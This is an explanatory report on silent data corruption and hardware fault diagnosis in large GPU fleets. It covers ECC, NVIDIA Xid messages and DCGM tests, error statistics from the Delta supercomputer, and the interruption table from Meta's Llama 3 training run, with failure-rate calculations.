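# Silent data corruption and hardware fault diagnosis in large GPU training and serving fleets

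## How GPUs fail and what the machine reports

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without signaling an error. For example, a processor multiplies two numbers and returns an incorrect product, and the program continues as if it were correct. This can happen on any computer, but it matters most in the large fleets of graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and serve artificial intelligence models. In training, thousands of GPUs work together for weeks or months to set a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. In serving, smaller groups of GPUs run the finished model to answer users' requests.

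A single GPU seldom fails, but a fleet of tens of thousands loses one every few hours or more often. Operators then have to work out which machine is at fault and whether it can return to service. They can often find the answer in the machine's logs. When they can't, they need tests, some of which require close access to the server or even to the model running on it.

### Three kinds of fault

Crashes are the easiest faults to notice because a program stops, a job hangs, or a GPU disappears from its server. Hardware is often not the cause. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts of the serving software over 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster of 918 GPUs. In 4,443 of these, the software came back on the same GPUs, with no sign of a serious hardware error on that server in the same week.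 The other 1,319 were ambiguous. Only three further episodes clearly required a GPU reset.

Another group is detected errors, in which a circuit on the chip detects a problem, such as a damaged value in memory or a failed transfer between GPUs, and the machine records it. The job may continue or stop, but the operator can start the diagnosis from that record.

Silent data corruption leaves no error record. It usually comes from a defective GPU, one with a lasting hardware fault that corrupts some computations, often only occasionally. According to Meta (2025), whether such a fault shows up depends on the data, voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age of the chip. A GPU can pass its checks for months before it starts to miscompute.

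Meta classifies errors slightly differently, as static (the device works or it does not), transient (dependent on load or other conditions) or silent. Sorting by the signal is more useful for diagnosis, though the categories overlap. For example, a silent error can produce an impossible value that crashes the job an hour later, so the crash is the first thing anyone sees.

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) classified 678 interruptions of a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Automation handled many of the hardware failures well, but the 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems or silent data corruption often needed manual investigation that took several hours to several days.

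### How ECC protects memory

Hardware detects errors best in memory. An error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits that let memory repair or report bits that have flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

A small example shows the principle. Take four data bits, 1 0 1 1, and write them as a square with two rows. Then add a check bit to each row and each column, so that every row and column contains an even number of ones:

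| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Check | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the top left bit flips to 0. Row 1 and column 1 now each have an odd number of ones. They cross at one bit, so the memory flips that bit back. Now suppose the bit in row 2, column 2 flips as well. Two rows and two columns are odd, and two different pairs of flips would explain the pattern, so the memory can report an error but cannot determine which pair to repair. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip somewhere else. The memory then "repairs" a correct bit, which adds a fourth error and makes every check pass. Real memory uses codes that need fewer check bits than this square, but the common ones also correct one flipped bit and detect two.

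According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, when ECC cannot correct an error, the GPU tries to contain it so that other programs can continue, and marks the affected page of memory as unusable. At the next reset, a mechanism called row remapping repairs the fault in hardware and makes the page available again.

These memory checks can't detect an arithmetic error, because the memory computes its check bits from whatever value arrives. If a faulty multiplier returns 40 for 6 × 7, the memory stores 40 with valid check bits, and every later read passes the check. The sample readout in Lenovo's repair guide *GPU problems* includes ECC counters for SRAM, the small, fast memory on the chip, and DRAM, the large main memory. Both count damage to stored data, so a GPU whose counters show no errors can still have a defective arithmetic unit.

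### Xid messages

When NVIDIA's driver, the software that connects the operating system to the GPU, meets an error, it writes a numbered message called an Xid error to the system log. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* gives this example:

`NVRM: Xid (PCI:0000:5a:00): 79, GPU has fallen off the bus.`

The part in brackets identifies the GPU, and 79 is the code. A few codes account for much of what an operator has to learn, and NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* describes them along these lines:

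| Code | What happened | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A program tried to use an invalid memory address; typically a software bug | Debug and restart the program |
| 48 | ECC found an error that it could not correct | Reset the GPU or reboot the server |
| 79 | The driver cannot reach the GPU over PCI Express, the link between GPU and server | Reboot or repair the server |
| 94 | An uncorrectable memory error stayed within one program | Restart that program; reset the GPU when convenient |
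| 95 | A memory error affected several programs | Reset the GPU before restarting them |

The response to an error is partly a policy choice, and it can reasonably differ between settings. For Xid 94, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, prescribes an automatic restart and leaves the server in use. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues prescribe a reset, because their recovery method reuses the weights already in GPU memory, which a memory error may have corrupted.

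A code is also weaker evidence of a cause than its label suggests. Xid 31 usually points to a programming mistake, but NVIDIA warns that corrupted memory or a bad link could damage a command and produce almost any error. Xid 74 marks a fault on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and a healthy GPU may report it because its neighbor failed. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs*, Google sends a machine to repair on codes that very probably indicate hardware failure, such as 74, 79 and 140, but looks for patterns before acting on some others.

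Messages can also be missing. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compared health signals on two Meta clusters and found that Xid 79 accompanied only 43 percent of PCI Express errors on one and 63 percent on the other. To address this, the team ran overlapping checks every five minutes so that one could catch what another missed. But when a GPU computes a wrong product and no circuit detects it, there is no message, and the operator has to look for the error.

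### What DCGM reads and tests

The standard tool is NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which both monitors and tests data center GPUs.

NVIDIA's background checks read counters without adding a workload or affecting the running program. The company's *Feature Overview* lists warnings for uncorrectable memory errors, failed row remapping, excessive heat or power, NVLink errors, and more than eight PCI Express retransmissions in a minute.

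DCGM's active tests give the GPU work and examine how it performs. Operators must first drain the machine, which means moving work off it. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* defines four levels, each of which includes the tests from the levels below it. The times are upper limits for a server with eight Hopper GPUs.

| Level | Time | Tests added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 seconds | Software, permissions and pending memory repairs |
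| 2 | 10.5 minutes | GPU memory, memory speed, PCI Express and NVLink |
| 3 | 35 minutes | Sustained matrix multiplication, steady compute load, high power, communication between GPUs |
| 4 | 2.25 hours | Longer memory tests and rapid swings in power |

The memory test at level 2 fills most of the GPU's memory with fixed patterns, reads them back and compares. A level 3 test multiplies large matrices at several precisions for a few minutes. This test is the most directly relevant to SDC, and NVIDIA's *Diagnostics* lists miscompares, results that differ from the expected value, among the faults the test can find. Level 4 also alternates random memory patterns for ten minutes and adds a "pulse" test that makes current spike to expose a weak power supply.

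So DCGM can catch a defective GPU only if the defect appears on those matrices during those minutes. Meta points out that there are too many possible data values for exhaustive testing to be practical. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in language model training, adds that demanding training workloads can activate defects in marginal chips that would probably pass the manufacturer's stress tests. According to NVIDIA's *Diagnostic Plugins*, a pass covers only the checks performed and does not establish that the GPU is healthy in general.

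Chip makers also supply deeper diagnostics, which stress-test a GPU taken out of service. NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) run as part of DCGM test levels 3 and 4. They check the numerical engines, data transfers and all the memory available to programs, according to NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD)*. Another set runs offline, outside the normal software environment. NVIDIA requires these offline diagnostics before it accepts a GPU for return, so a failed DCGM test alone does not get the chip replaced.

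### How one wrong number spreads

A large model needs far more computing than one GPU can supply, so engineers divide the training work in several ways at once. Data parallelism trains several copies of the model, called replicas, on different text. Inside a replica, tensor parallelism splits individual matrix operations between GPUs, and pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta system with 10 to 20 replicas, each spread over thousands of GPUs. In each step, which takes about 20 seconds, the GPUs compute gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. GPUs in the same position in different replicas then add their gradients, and each applies the sum to its own weights.

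Summing gradients across replicas spreads one replica's error to all of them. Suppose four replicas should compute gradients of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for one weight, which sum to 0.8. If a defective GPU returns 6.1 instead of 0.1, all four replicas receive 6.8 and change the weight by the same wrong amount. Comparing the replicas afterwards doesn't reveal the error, because their weights still match.

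Meta distinguishes two common outcomes of silent data corruption in training. The corruption may produce a NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Anything added to a NaN is also a NaN, so the NaN spreads through the whole cluster and may halt it. This failure is disruptive but visible. The corruption may instead produce a wrong gradient of plausible size, in which case training appears to progress and the effect can take weeks or months to show.

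The standard remedy for a crash is to reload the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer's working values and the current position in the training data. Meta's system writes one every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. Checkpoints are much less effective against SDC, because the saved copy may already contain wrong numbers and the restarted job will use the defective GPU again unless someone has found it.

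### Why healthy hardware can give different answers

Running the same calculation twice and comparing the results can find a GPU that miscomputes. But two runs on healthy GPUs can also differ, because computers round numbers after each operation and the order of the operations changes the rounding.

Consider a common 16-bit number format, which keeps eleven significant binary digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Now add 2,048, 1 and 1:

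- (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048. The first addition should give 2,049, which the format cannot hold, so it rounds to 2,048. The second addition does the same.
- 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050. The small numbers combine first, and the format can hold the result.

Two GPUs can produce slightly different results from the same calculation without any hardware fault. A GPU adds thousands of partial results in parallel, and the order, which affects rounding, can vary with which part finishes first or which routine the software selects. In training, each step builds on the one before, so a tiny difference can grow.

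Deterministic replay removes this ambiguity by running the same computation again with everything fixed, so that healthy hardware gives identical bits. Salpekar and colleagues fix the training data, turn off flash attention optimizations, force NVIDIA's neural network library to use repeatable algorithms, and disable the tuner that picks the fastest routine. They then run the same training on single servers and compare the resulting checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the rest is suspect. The replay is slower than the production job and uses somewhat different routines, so it may miss a defect that only the faster routines trigger.

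### A common rate for comparing fleets

Operators publish failures per day, per server or per training run, which makes their fleets hard to compare. Events per million GPU-hours offers a common base, where a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour:

rate = events ÷ (number of GPUs × hours) × 1,000,000

Kokolis and colleagues report 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days on the larger of their two clusters and 2.34 on the smaller. Each node is a server with eight A100 GPUs, so 1,000 node-days is 1,000 × 8 × 24 = 192,000 GPU-hours. The larger cluster therefore had 6.50 ÷ 192,000 × 1,000,000 = 33.9 failures per million GPU-hours, and the smaller had 12.2. At the larger cluster's rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs should fail about every 1.8 hours, which matches the paper's projection.

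The figure depends heavily on what counts as an event. Kokolis and colleagues include failures of network links and file systems as well as GPUs, and count only jobs on more than 128 GPUs. Their rate ranged from about 13 to 91 per million over the year. Some of that variation was real, but new health checks raised the apparent rate by exposing failures that had probably been occurring already.

Meta's newer figures need similar care. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or about 33 failures per million GPU-hours. Their job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 12 per million GPU-hours if each server held eight GPUs. A larger job should fail more often, but its rate per GPU should stay about the same if failures are independent. Something other than job size must therefore differ, perhaps the hardware,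 the longer network or the definition of a failure.

On the NVIDIA serving cluster, the failure rate varies by a factor of about 2,000 depending on which event is counted as a failure. The cluster's 918 GPUs ran for up to 2.8 million GPU-hours, which works out to at least 2,000 restarts and about one clear GPU reset per million GPU-hours.

The number of SDC events can be much higher than the number of defective machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced their 37 numerical interruptions to seven servers. Had the operators found each server at its first interruption, the same hardware would have produced far fewer events.

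### Telemetry, host and workload access

How quickly an operator finds such a server depends partly on the investigators' permissions. Telemetry access lets them read error counts, temperatures and similar measurements, but no model data. This is enough to monitor Xid messages and DCGM's background warnings.

The deeper hardware tests described in NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) Plugin* require host access, meaning administrator rights on the server that holds the GPU. The script that collects logs for an NVIDIA bug report also requires it. Customers who rent GPUs may not have this access, and NVIDIA advises them in its Xid catalog to go through their provider for these kinds of actions.

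Engineers need workload access, meaning access to the running model, its weights and its data, to replay the exact training step that went wrong. Some replays can use a harmless test model instead, because a defective GPU may also fail on that. Meta uses deterministic training in this way.

A model's weights sit in GPU memory while it runs, and the recovery tools of Saereesitthipitak and colleagues show that host software can share that memory with another process or save it to disk. An owner worried about weight theft therefore has reason to limit both host and workload access, through staff permissions or through confidential computing mode, a GPU setting that shields memory and code from whoever runs the server.

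## Xid and ECC errors on the Delta supercomputer

Delta is a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that serves university researchers across the United States. Its operators keep a record of every job and the system logs, which include the driver's Xid messages. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) used both in *Story of Two GPUs* to work out how often GPUs report errors and what happens to the jobs running on them.

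The study covers 1,056 GPUs, of which 448 are A100s and 608 are newer H100s. It follows the A100s for 895 days from October 2022 to March 2025 (9.6 million GPU-hours) and the H100s for 146 days from October 2024 (2.1 million GPU-hours). According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*, each H100 is part of a GH200 "superchip" that also contains a CPU, and each server holds four superchips.

### From log lines to errors

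A malfunctioning GPU can log the same message thousands of times. Cui and colleagues therefore merged identical messages from the same GPU if each came within five seconds of the one before. For example, messages at 0, 3, 7 and 20 seconds count as two errors, because the first three are merged. A shorter window left more duplicates, and a longer one made little difference.

Even after merging, one bad GPU can account for most of the errors counted. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also covered the months of testing before Delta entered full operation and 400 A40 GPUs. A single GPU produced 99 percent of the 38,905 uncontained memory errors in that data. One error persisted for 17 days and generated over a million duplicate log lines. Excluding the worst GPUs for each type of error raised the mean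 time between errors on a server from 67 to 190 hours.

The later version leaves out the testing period, when errors across the system's A100s occurred 0.15 hours apart on average, compared with 1.4 hours in normal operation.

### How often each part reported an error

The table gives the main results for normal operation, with A100 figures before H100 figures. The rates per million GPU-hours are calculated from the published counts.

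| Error | Count | Mean hours between errors on one server | Errors per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit (Xid 31) | 8,863 / 1,737 | 257 / 307 | 921 / 815 |
| Control processor (Xid 119 and 120) | 3,857 / 3 | 590 / 177,536 | 401 / 1.4 |
| NVLink (Xid 74) | 1,922 / 0 | 1,185 / none | 200 / 0 |
| Link to the power management unit (Xid 122 and 123) | 77 / 0 | 29,570 / none | 8.0 / 0 |
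| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 / 24 | 66,967 / 22,192 | 3.5 / 11.3 |
| GPU off the bus (Xid 79) | 10 / 0 | 227,668 / none | 1.0 / 0 |
| All listed errors and memory repairs | 14,821 / 1,821 | 154 / 292 | 1,540 / 855 |

Xid 31 accounts for 60 percent of the A100 errors and 95 percent of the H100 errors. It comes from the memory management unit, which translates a program's addresses into physical memory locations. Cui and colleagues class it as a hardware error, although a bug in the user's program usually causes it.

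Hardware does cause some of these errors. On the A100s, 88 percent of failures on the link to the power management unit, which regulates the chip's frequency and voltage, led to an Xid 31 almost immediately. But that link failed only 77 times, so its failures account for fewer than 70 of the 8,863 errors. Without Xid 31, the overall error rates fall to about 619 per million GPU-hours for the A100s and 39 for the H100s.

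The GPU System Processor (GSP), a control processor that takes over driver tasks from the CPU, was the A100's most troublesome component. If it stops responding to the driver, the GPU usually becomes unusable until someone resets it or reboots the server. On October 11, 2022, one such error ended a job within the same second, and draining and rebooting the server took another 23 hours. Faulty firmware or demanding work can cause the problem, and Delta's staff often saw it during heavy machine learning benchmarks. Amazon Web Services recommends turning the GSP off for stability, although this reduces performance somewhat.

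NVLink errors were common on the A100s but often harmless, because the link detects damaged data with a checksum and resends it. However, 42 percent of the errors affected at least two GPUs, and in two incidents staff had to reset GPUs, which interrupted service for more than two hours.

### Corrected memory errors

The driver doesn't log single-bit errors that ECC corrects, so Cui and colleagues could not count them. For *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) read the ECC counters on Delta's A100s and A40s every minute through DCGM. Over 388 days, ECC corrected 173,936 single-bit errors, all on 43 of the 849 GPUs. Nearly two-thirds of them occurred on one day, August 14, 2023.

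Counting each increase between two readings as one event reduces the 173,936 errors to 3,324 events, or about 454 per million GPU-hours. Double-bit errors, which ECC can detect but not correct, occurred in only two events, or 0.3 per million GPU-hours.

Zhu and colleagues also studied Polaris and Perlmutter, two other supercomputers with A100s, and stress that the rates of individual double-bit errors differ by more than a thousandfold between systems. When errors are grouped into events, Polaris had 3.0 per million GPU-hours, about 11 times Delta's rate, and Perlmutter had 1.7. Events are the better measure for an operator because a single double-bit error is enough to stop a program. Delta had only two events, so even the elevenfold difference is uncertain.

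Corrected errors give some warning of worse ones. On Perlmutter, 29 of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors also had single-bit errors, often on the same day. But 344 GPUs had single-bit errors, so removing them all would have taken out more than ten GPUs for each one that later had a double-bit error. Temperature correlated only weakly with errors on all three machines.

### How a GPU recovers from a memory error

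An uncorrectable memory error is either a double-bit error or a repeated single-bit error at the same location. The recovery outlined in the previous section has several steps, most of which leave a code in the log:

1. The driver ends the program that was using the damaged memory, so that the wrong value cannot spread. This is containment, and the driver logs Xid 94 if it succeeds or Xid 95 if it fails.
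2. The driver marks the surrounding page of memory as unusable.
3. The driver records that a spare row of memory should replace the faulty one. It logs Xid 63 if this works and Xid 64 if it doesn't.
4. At the next reset, the GPU switches to the spare row permanently. This is row remapping.

According to NVIDIA (2023), a GPU can remap up to 512 memory rows, with at most eight in each bank (a subdivision of the memory). Remapping fails when either limit is reached or when a previously remapped row goes bad again. The GPU then qualifies for return if NVIDIA's field diagnostic confirms the failure.

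On Delta's H100s, row remapping handled 59 percent of uncorrectable errors. In another 33 percent, remapping failed but containment limited the damage. Cui and colleagues add the two figures and conclude that the recovery mechanisms mitigated 92 percent of the errors.

"Mitigated" means that the GPU remained usable, even though the job usually failed. All ten jobs that encountered a contained error failed, as did all five that encountered a double-bit error. In the earlier data, which included the testing period, one of the ten jobs that encountered a double-bit error did not fail.

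Repair time can vary widely, even on the same H100 server. On November 6, 2024, a double-bit error ended a job that had been running for nearly 23 hours, and the server accepted no new work for 19 hours. Five days later, a contained error ended another job, and the server was back in service after two minutes.

The 92 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the raw counts. If containment failed in 8 percent of 24 errors, there should be about two uncontained errors on the H100s, but the logs contain 19. In the earlier data, uncontained errors appeared without any related message before or after them. If the same is true here, the calculation would miss most of them. On Delta, uncontained errors outnumbered contained ones 30 to 27, although NVIDIA describes uncontained errors as rare.

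### Why the H100s differed from the A100s

An H100 averaged 88,768 hours between uncorrectable memory errors, while the older A100 averaged 283,271 hours, 3.2 times as long. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to memory size, because an H100 has 96 gigabytes and an A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's interval was only about a quarter shorter. They suggest that lower signaling voltage and the difficulty of cooling more memory stacks might account for the rest, but with 34 errors on one model and 24 on the other, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

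Larger memory does not fully explain the increase, because it should have raised both single-bit and double-bit errors. Repeated single-bit errors occurred at almost the same rate in both generations, about 3.4 per million GPU-hours on the A100s and 3.3 on the H100s. The whole increase came from double-bit errors, of which the A100s had one and the H100s had 17.

The team also argues that NVIDIA provides too few spare rows, since the limit is still 512 although the memory has grown. It cites eight failed remappings on the H100s and none on the A100s. But all 608 H100s together logged only 16 successful remappings during the study, so it is unlikely that any of them had used all 512 spare rows. Several faults in one bank, or a second fault in a remapped row, would fit the numbers better.

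Outside the memory, the H100s did far better, with three control processor errors and no NVLink errors. Cui and colleagues credit the closer integration of CPU and GPU in the superchip, and newer drivers that Delta's staff also found more stable. The study can't separate these causes, because the H100 data cover only the last five months. An H100 sold as a separate card might not show the same improvement. The researchers tested NVLink on one server to check that it was working, but they acknowledge that a change in how the driver logs NVLink errors could partly explain the absence of recorded errors.

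The two GPU models ran under similar conditions. The A100s averaged 40°C and 51% utilization, and the H100s averaged 37°C and 41%. Replacements followed the same pattern as the errors. Staff replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s that had memory errors and failed remappings.

### Which errors ended jobs

Cui and colleagues linked a job failure to a GPU error if the error occurred in the 20 seconds before the failure. For each error, the table shows how many of the jobs that encountered it then failed.

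| Error | A100 jobs that failed | H100 jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit | 3,206 of 3,543 | 93 of 126 |
| NVLink | 43 of 80 | none affected |
| Link to the power management unit | 40 of 41 | none affected |
| Control processor | 31 of 31 | none affected |
| Contained memory error | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Double-bit memory error | none affected | 5 of 5 |
| Failed row remapping | none affected | 3 of 3 |
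| Successful row remapping | none affected | 2 of 2 |

A job can appear in more than one row. Overall, 3,359 jobs failed just after a GPU error, about 2 percent of the roughly 179,000 failed jobs in the study. All but 60 of these jobs had encountered an Xid 31 error. In many of those cases, a bug in the program, rather than a GPU fault, probably caused both the error message and the failure.

At most 119 A100 jobs failed after a GPU error other than Xid 31, or about 12 per million GPU-hours. This is close to the rate on the smaller Meta cluster in the previous section, although Meta's figure also includes network and storage failures.

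The A100s logged 3,857 control processor errors, but only 31 jobs encountered one. The number of separate faults is probably well below 3,857, because a stuck processor can repeat its message and each repeat counts as a new error if more than five seconds have passed. The number of lost jobs may be above 31, since the count leaves out jobs that hung without the scheduler ending them.

### Availability

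Cui and colleagues computed availability, the share of time that a server can accept work, from the mean time between errors and the mean time to return a server to service:

availability = time between errors ÷ (time between errors + repair time)

Availability is 154 ÷ (154 + 0.88), or 99.4 percent, for the A100s and 292 ÷ (292 + 2.2), or 99.3 percent, for the H100s. At these rates, a server averages 9 or 10 minutes of downtime per day.

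The formula treats every listed error as an outage, including the Xid 31 errors that need only a program restart, so real availability was probably higher. The paper also reports 5,700 server-hours lost to GPU downtime, which would give 99.8 percent availability over about 2.8 million server-hours. But the earlier version gives the same downtime total for a different set of machines, so the number may be out of date.

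Small outages add up when a job needs every GPU at once. In a simulation, a month-long job on 608 H100s needed 31 spare GPUs, about 5 percent, to be available 99.9 percent of the time. Cutting the repair time from 2.2 hours to five minutes reduced the number of spares needed to 2 percent.

### What the logs leave out

The logs contain only errors that the hardware detects and the driver records, and sometimes a server locks up before the driver can record anything. Delta's staff recorded 27 such lockups on A100 servers and nine on H100 servers. Cui and colleagues consider them negligible next to thousands of errors, but the A100 figure is nearly three times the number of GPUs that fell off the bus.

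The choice of codes also affects the totals. The team left out Xid 13 and 43 because user programs usually cause them. The earlier version reported 70 cases of Xid 136 on the H100s, more than for any other code, and noted that NVIDIA's manual did not explain it. The later table omits Xid 136.

These records do not include silent data corruption. Neither study checked whether the GPUs' calculations were correct, so the Delta figures don't show the rate of defective GPUs that return wrong results. The ECC counts can't be used to estimate that rate either, because ByteDance's investigations, described later, found no link between those counts and silent errors.

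The researchers needed fairly little access. They used system logs, the job scheduler's database and DCGM readings taken once a minute, and they consulted the staff who ran the machine. Staff needed host access to reset GPUs and reboot servers, but no one had to open a user's model or data.

Privacy rules limited the analysis. Cui and colleagues published their software but not the raw records, which contain user names, email addresses and project names. They also could not read the job scripts, so they identified machine learning jobs from the software loaded and from words such as "train" in the job names. Zhu and colleagues had no job records, so they could not determine which programs were running when the errors occurred.

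## Meta's Llama 3 training run and its 419 unexpected interruptions

On Delta, a GPU error usually crashed only one researcher's job, but when a company trains one model on a whole cluster, an error in any of its thousands of GPUs can stop all the work. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, this way on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of the unexpected interruptions during 54 days of that run in a single table, which several later estimates of GPU reliability are based on.

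Each server held eight GPUs and two CPUs. In the main layout for 16,384 GPUs, each replica of the model occupied 128 GPUs, and 128 replicas trained in parallel. One failed GPU could force all 128 replicas to restart from the last checkpoint.

### What stopped the job

The job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of these stops, for firmware upgrades, configuration changes and similar work, and the other 419 were unexpected. The table gives Meta's counts, with shares and rates calculated from them.

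| Cause | Interruptions | Share | Per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% | 6.97 |
| HBM3, the GPU's main memory | 72 | 17.2% | 3.39 |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% | 2.54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% | 1.65 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% | 1.51 |
| SRAM, the memory on the GPU chip | 19 | 4.5% | 0.89 |
| GPU System Processor | 17 | 4.1% | 0.80 |
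| Network card | 7 | 1.7% | 0.33 |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% | 0.33 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| GPU cooling contact and sensors | 6 | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| Storage drives and power supplies (3 each) | 6 | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| Chassis, expansion boards, CPUs, system memory and other dependencies (2 each) | 10 | 2.4% | 0.47 |
| Total | 419 | 100% | 19.7 |

The "Faulty GPU" category is broad and includes NVLink failures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. Together with the rows for GPU memory, the control processor, silent corruption and cooling, it accounts for 268 interruptions. CPUs caused only two. Even after adjusting for the cluster's four GPUs per CPU, each GPU was more than 30 times as likely as each CPU to stop the job.

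The paper attributes 30.1 percent of the interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35.3 percent. The count of 148 is almost certainly right, because the counts add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only 94.9. The other printed percentages are correct. The error carries over into the paper's total for GPU problems, which should be 64.0 percent instead of 58.7. Tom's Hardware repeated both wrong figures.

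Meta also attributes about 78 percent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. This matches the counts if hardware means GPUs, other server parts, unplanned maintenance and the seven unexplained timeouts, which total 328 interruptions. Including network switches and cables would raise the share to 87 percent.

### Interruptions per million GPU-hours

The 54 days contain 1,296 hours, which gives:

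- 16,384 GPUs × 1,296 hours = 21.2 million GPU-hours
- 1,296 hours ÷ 419 interruptions = 3.1 hours between interruptions
- 419 ÷ 21.2 million GPU-hours = 19.7 interruptions per million GPU-hours

This assumes all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout. The paper describes a stage of training on 8,192 GPUs, and if some of the 54 days fell in that stage, the true rate was higher.

Some sources give a shorter average time to failure. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through interruptions, puts it at 2.7 hours. Dividing 1,296 hours by all 466 stops gives 2.78 hours, so this figure evidently includes planned maintenance. Including it is fair when measuring how often training stopped, but it overstates the failure rate.

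The Llama 3 cluster had 19.7 interruptions per million GPU-hours, which falls between the rates for Meta's two research clusters, 33.9 and 12.2. Delta's H100 superchips had few control processor errors, but this improvement over its A100s doesn't seem to depend on the superchip. Meta's H100s sat in ordinary servers with separate CPUs, and their control processors caused only 0.8 interruptions per million GPU-hours, while those on Delta's A100s ended 3.2 jobs per million GPU-hours.

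### The six silent errors

Silent data corruption caused six interruptions, an average of one every nine days. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.6 per million GPU-hours. Meta describes these cases as suspected, not confirmed, hardware problems.

The count excludes errors that never stopped the job. The paper reports few loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error, and no need to intervene to correct diverging training. Severe corruption is therefore unlikely to have gone unnoticed for long, but small errors in the gradients could have. Meta tests its fleet for silent errors directly, and ByteDance checks for them inside running jobs. Both methods are described later.

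The six interruptions may also have come from fewer than six defective GPUs. In Meta's newer job on about 32,000 GPUs, seven servers produced all 37 numerical interruptions. At that concentration, one or two servers could have produced all six in the Llama 3 run. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the newer job had about 0.65 numerical interruptions per million GPU-hours, more than twice the Llama 3 rate, although the newer job's category is wider.

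### Why 11 percent a year is a loose estimate

A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report estimated that about 11 percent of the GPUs would fail in a year. The calculation takes all interruptions in the GPU category, divides them by the number of GPUs and scales the result from 54 days to a year. The reader used 270 interruptions, but the correct sum is 268:

268 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 11.1 percent

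This estimate is the number of interruptions per GPU per year, and many of the affected GPUs probably returned to service. A reset can clear a stuck control processor, and row remapping can repair damaged memory. One GPU can also stop the job several times before anyone removes it. Counting only the 148 "faulty GPU" interruptions lowers the estimate to 6.1 percent, and some of those interruptions were NVLink failures, which a neighboring GPU may have caused.

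Replacements are a better measure where operators publish them. On Delta, staff replaced two of 608 H100s in 146 days, equivalent to 0.8 percent a year. Two replacements are very few, and those GPUs had lighter work than Meta's, so the rate in a busy training cluster may well be higher. The Llama 3 table lacks the information needed to calculate an annual failure rate, and it could understate replacements because it leaves out any GPUs that staff withdrew during planned maintenance.

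*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, from Epoch AI, takes a similar shortcut. It divides the GPU-hours by all 419 interruptions and concludes that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or six years. This counts software bugs and bad network cables as GPU failures. Counting only the 268 GPU interruptions gives about 79,000 hours, or nine years. The difference matters less for Epoch AI's own question, how much time restarts take, because a software bug also stops the job.

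### How failure time shrinks with job size

If GPUs fail independently and any failure stops the job, the expected time between failures is:

hours between failures = 1,000,000 ÷ (failures per million GPU-hours × number of GPUs)

Doubling the number of GPUs should therefore halve the time between failures. Meta's research clusters are a good test of this because they ran jobs of many sizes over 11 months. Kokolis and colleagues found an average of 47.7 days between failures for jobs on eight GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024. With 128 times as many GPUs, the larger jobs should fail every 47.7 ÷ 128 days, or 8.9 hours, which is close to the measured figure. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who published notes on the study, considers this unsurprising. The result confirms that each server is a single point of failure, and he thinks the paper's formal model adds little to that.

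The measured times are harder to reconcile with the larger cluster's overall rate. At 33.9 failures per million GPU-hours, a job on 1,024 GPUs should run for about 29 hours before failing, more than three times the measured time. Repeated failures of the same job may explain part of the gap. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and went back into the queue 35 times, and its restarts displaced other jobs 548 times.

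The next table applies the formula to the larger research cluster's rate and to the Llama 3 rate.

| GPUs in the job | At 33.9 failures per million GPU-hours | At 19.7 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 154 days | 264 days |
| 1,024 | 29 hours | 50 hours |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes |

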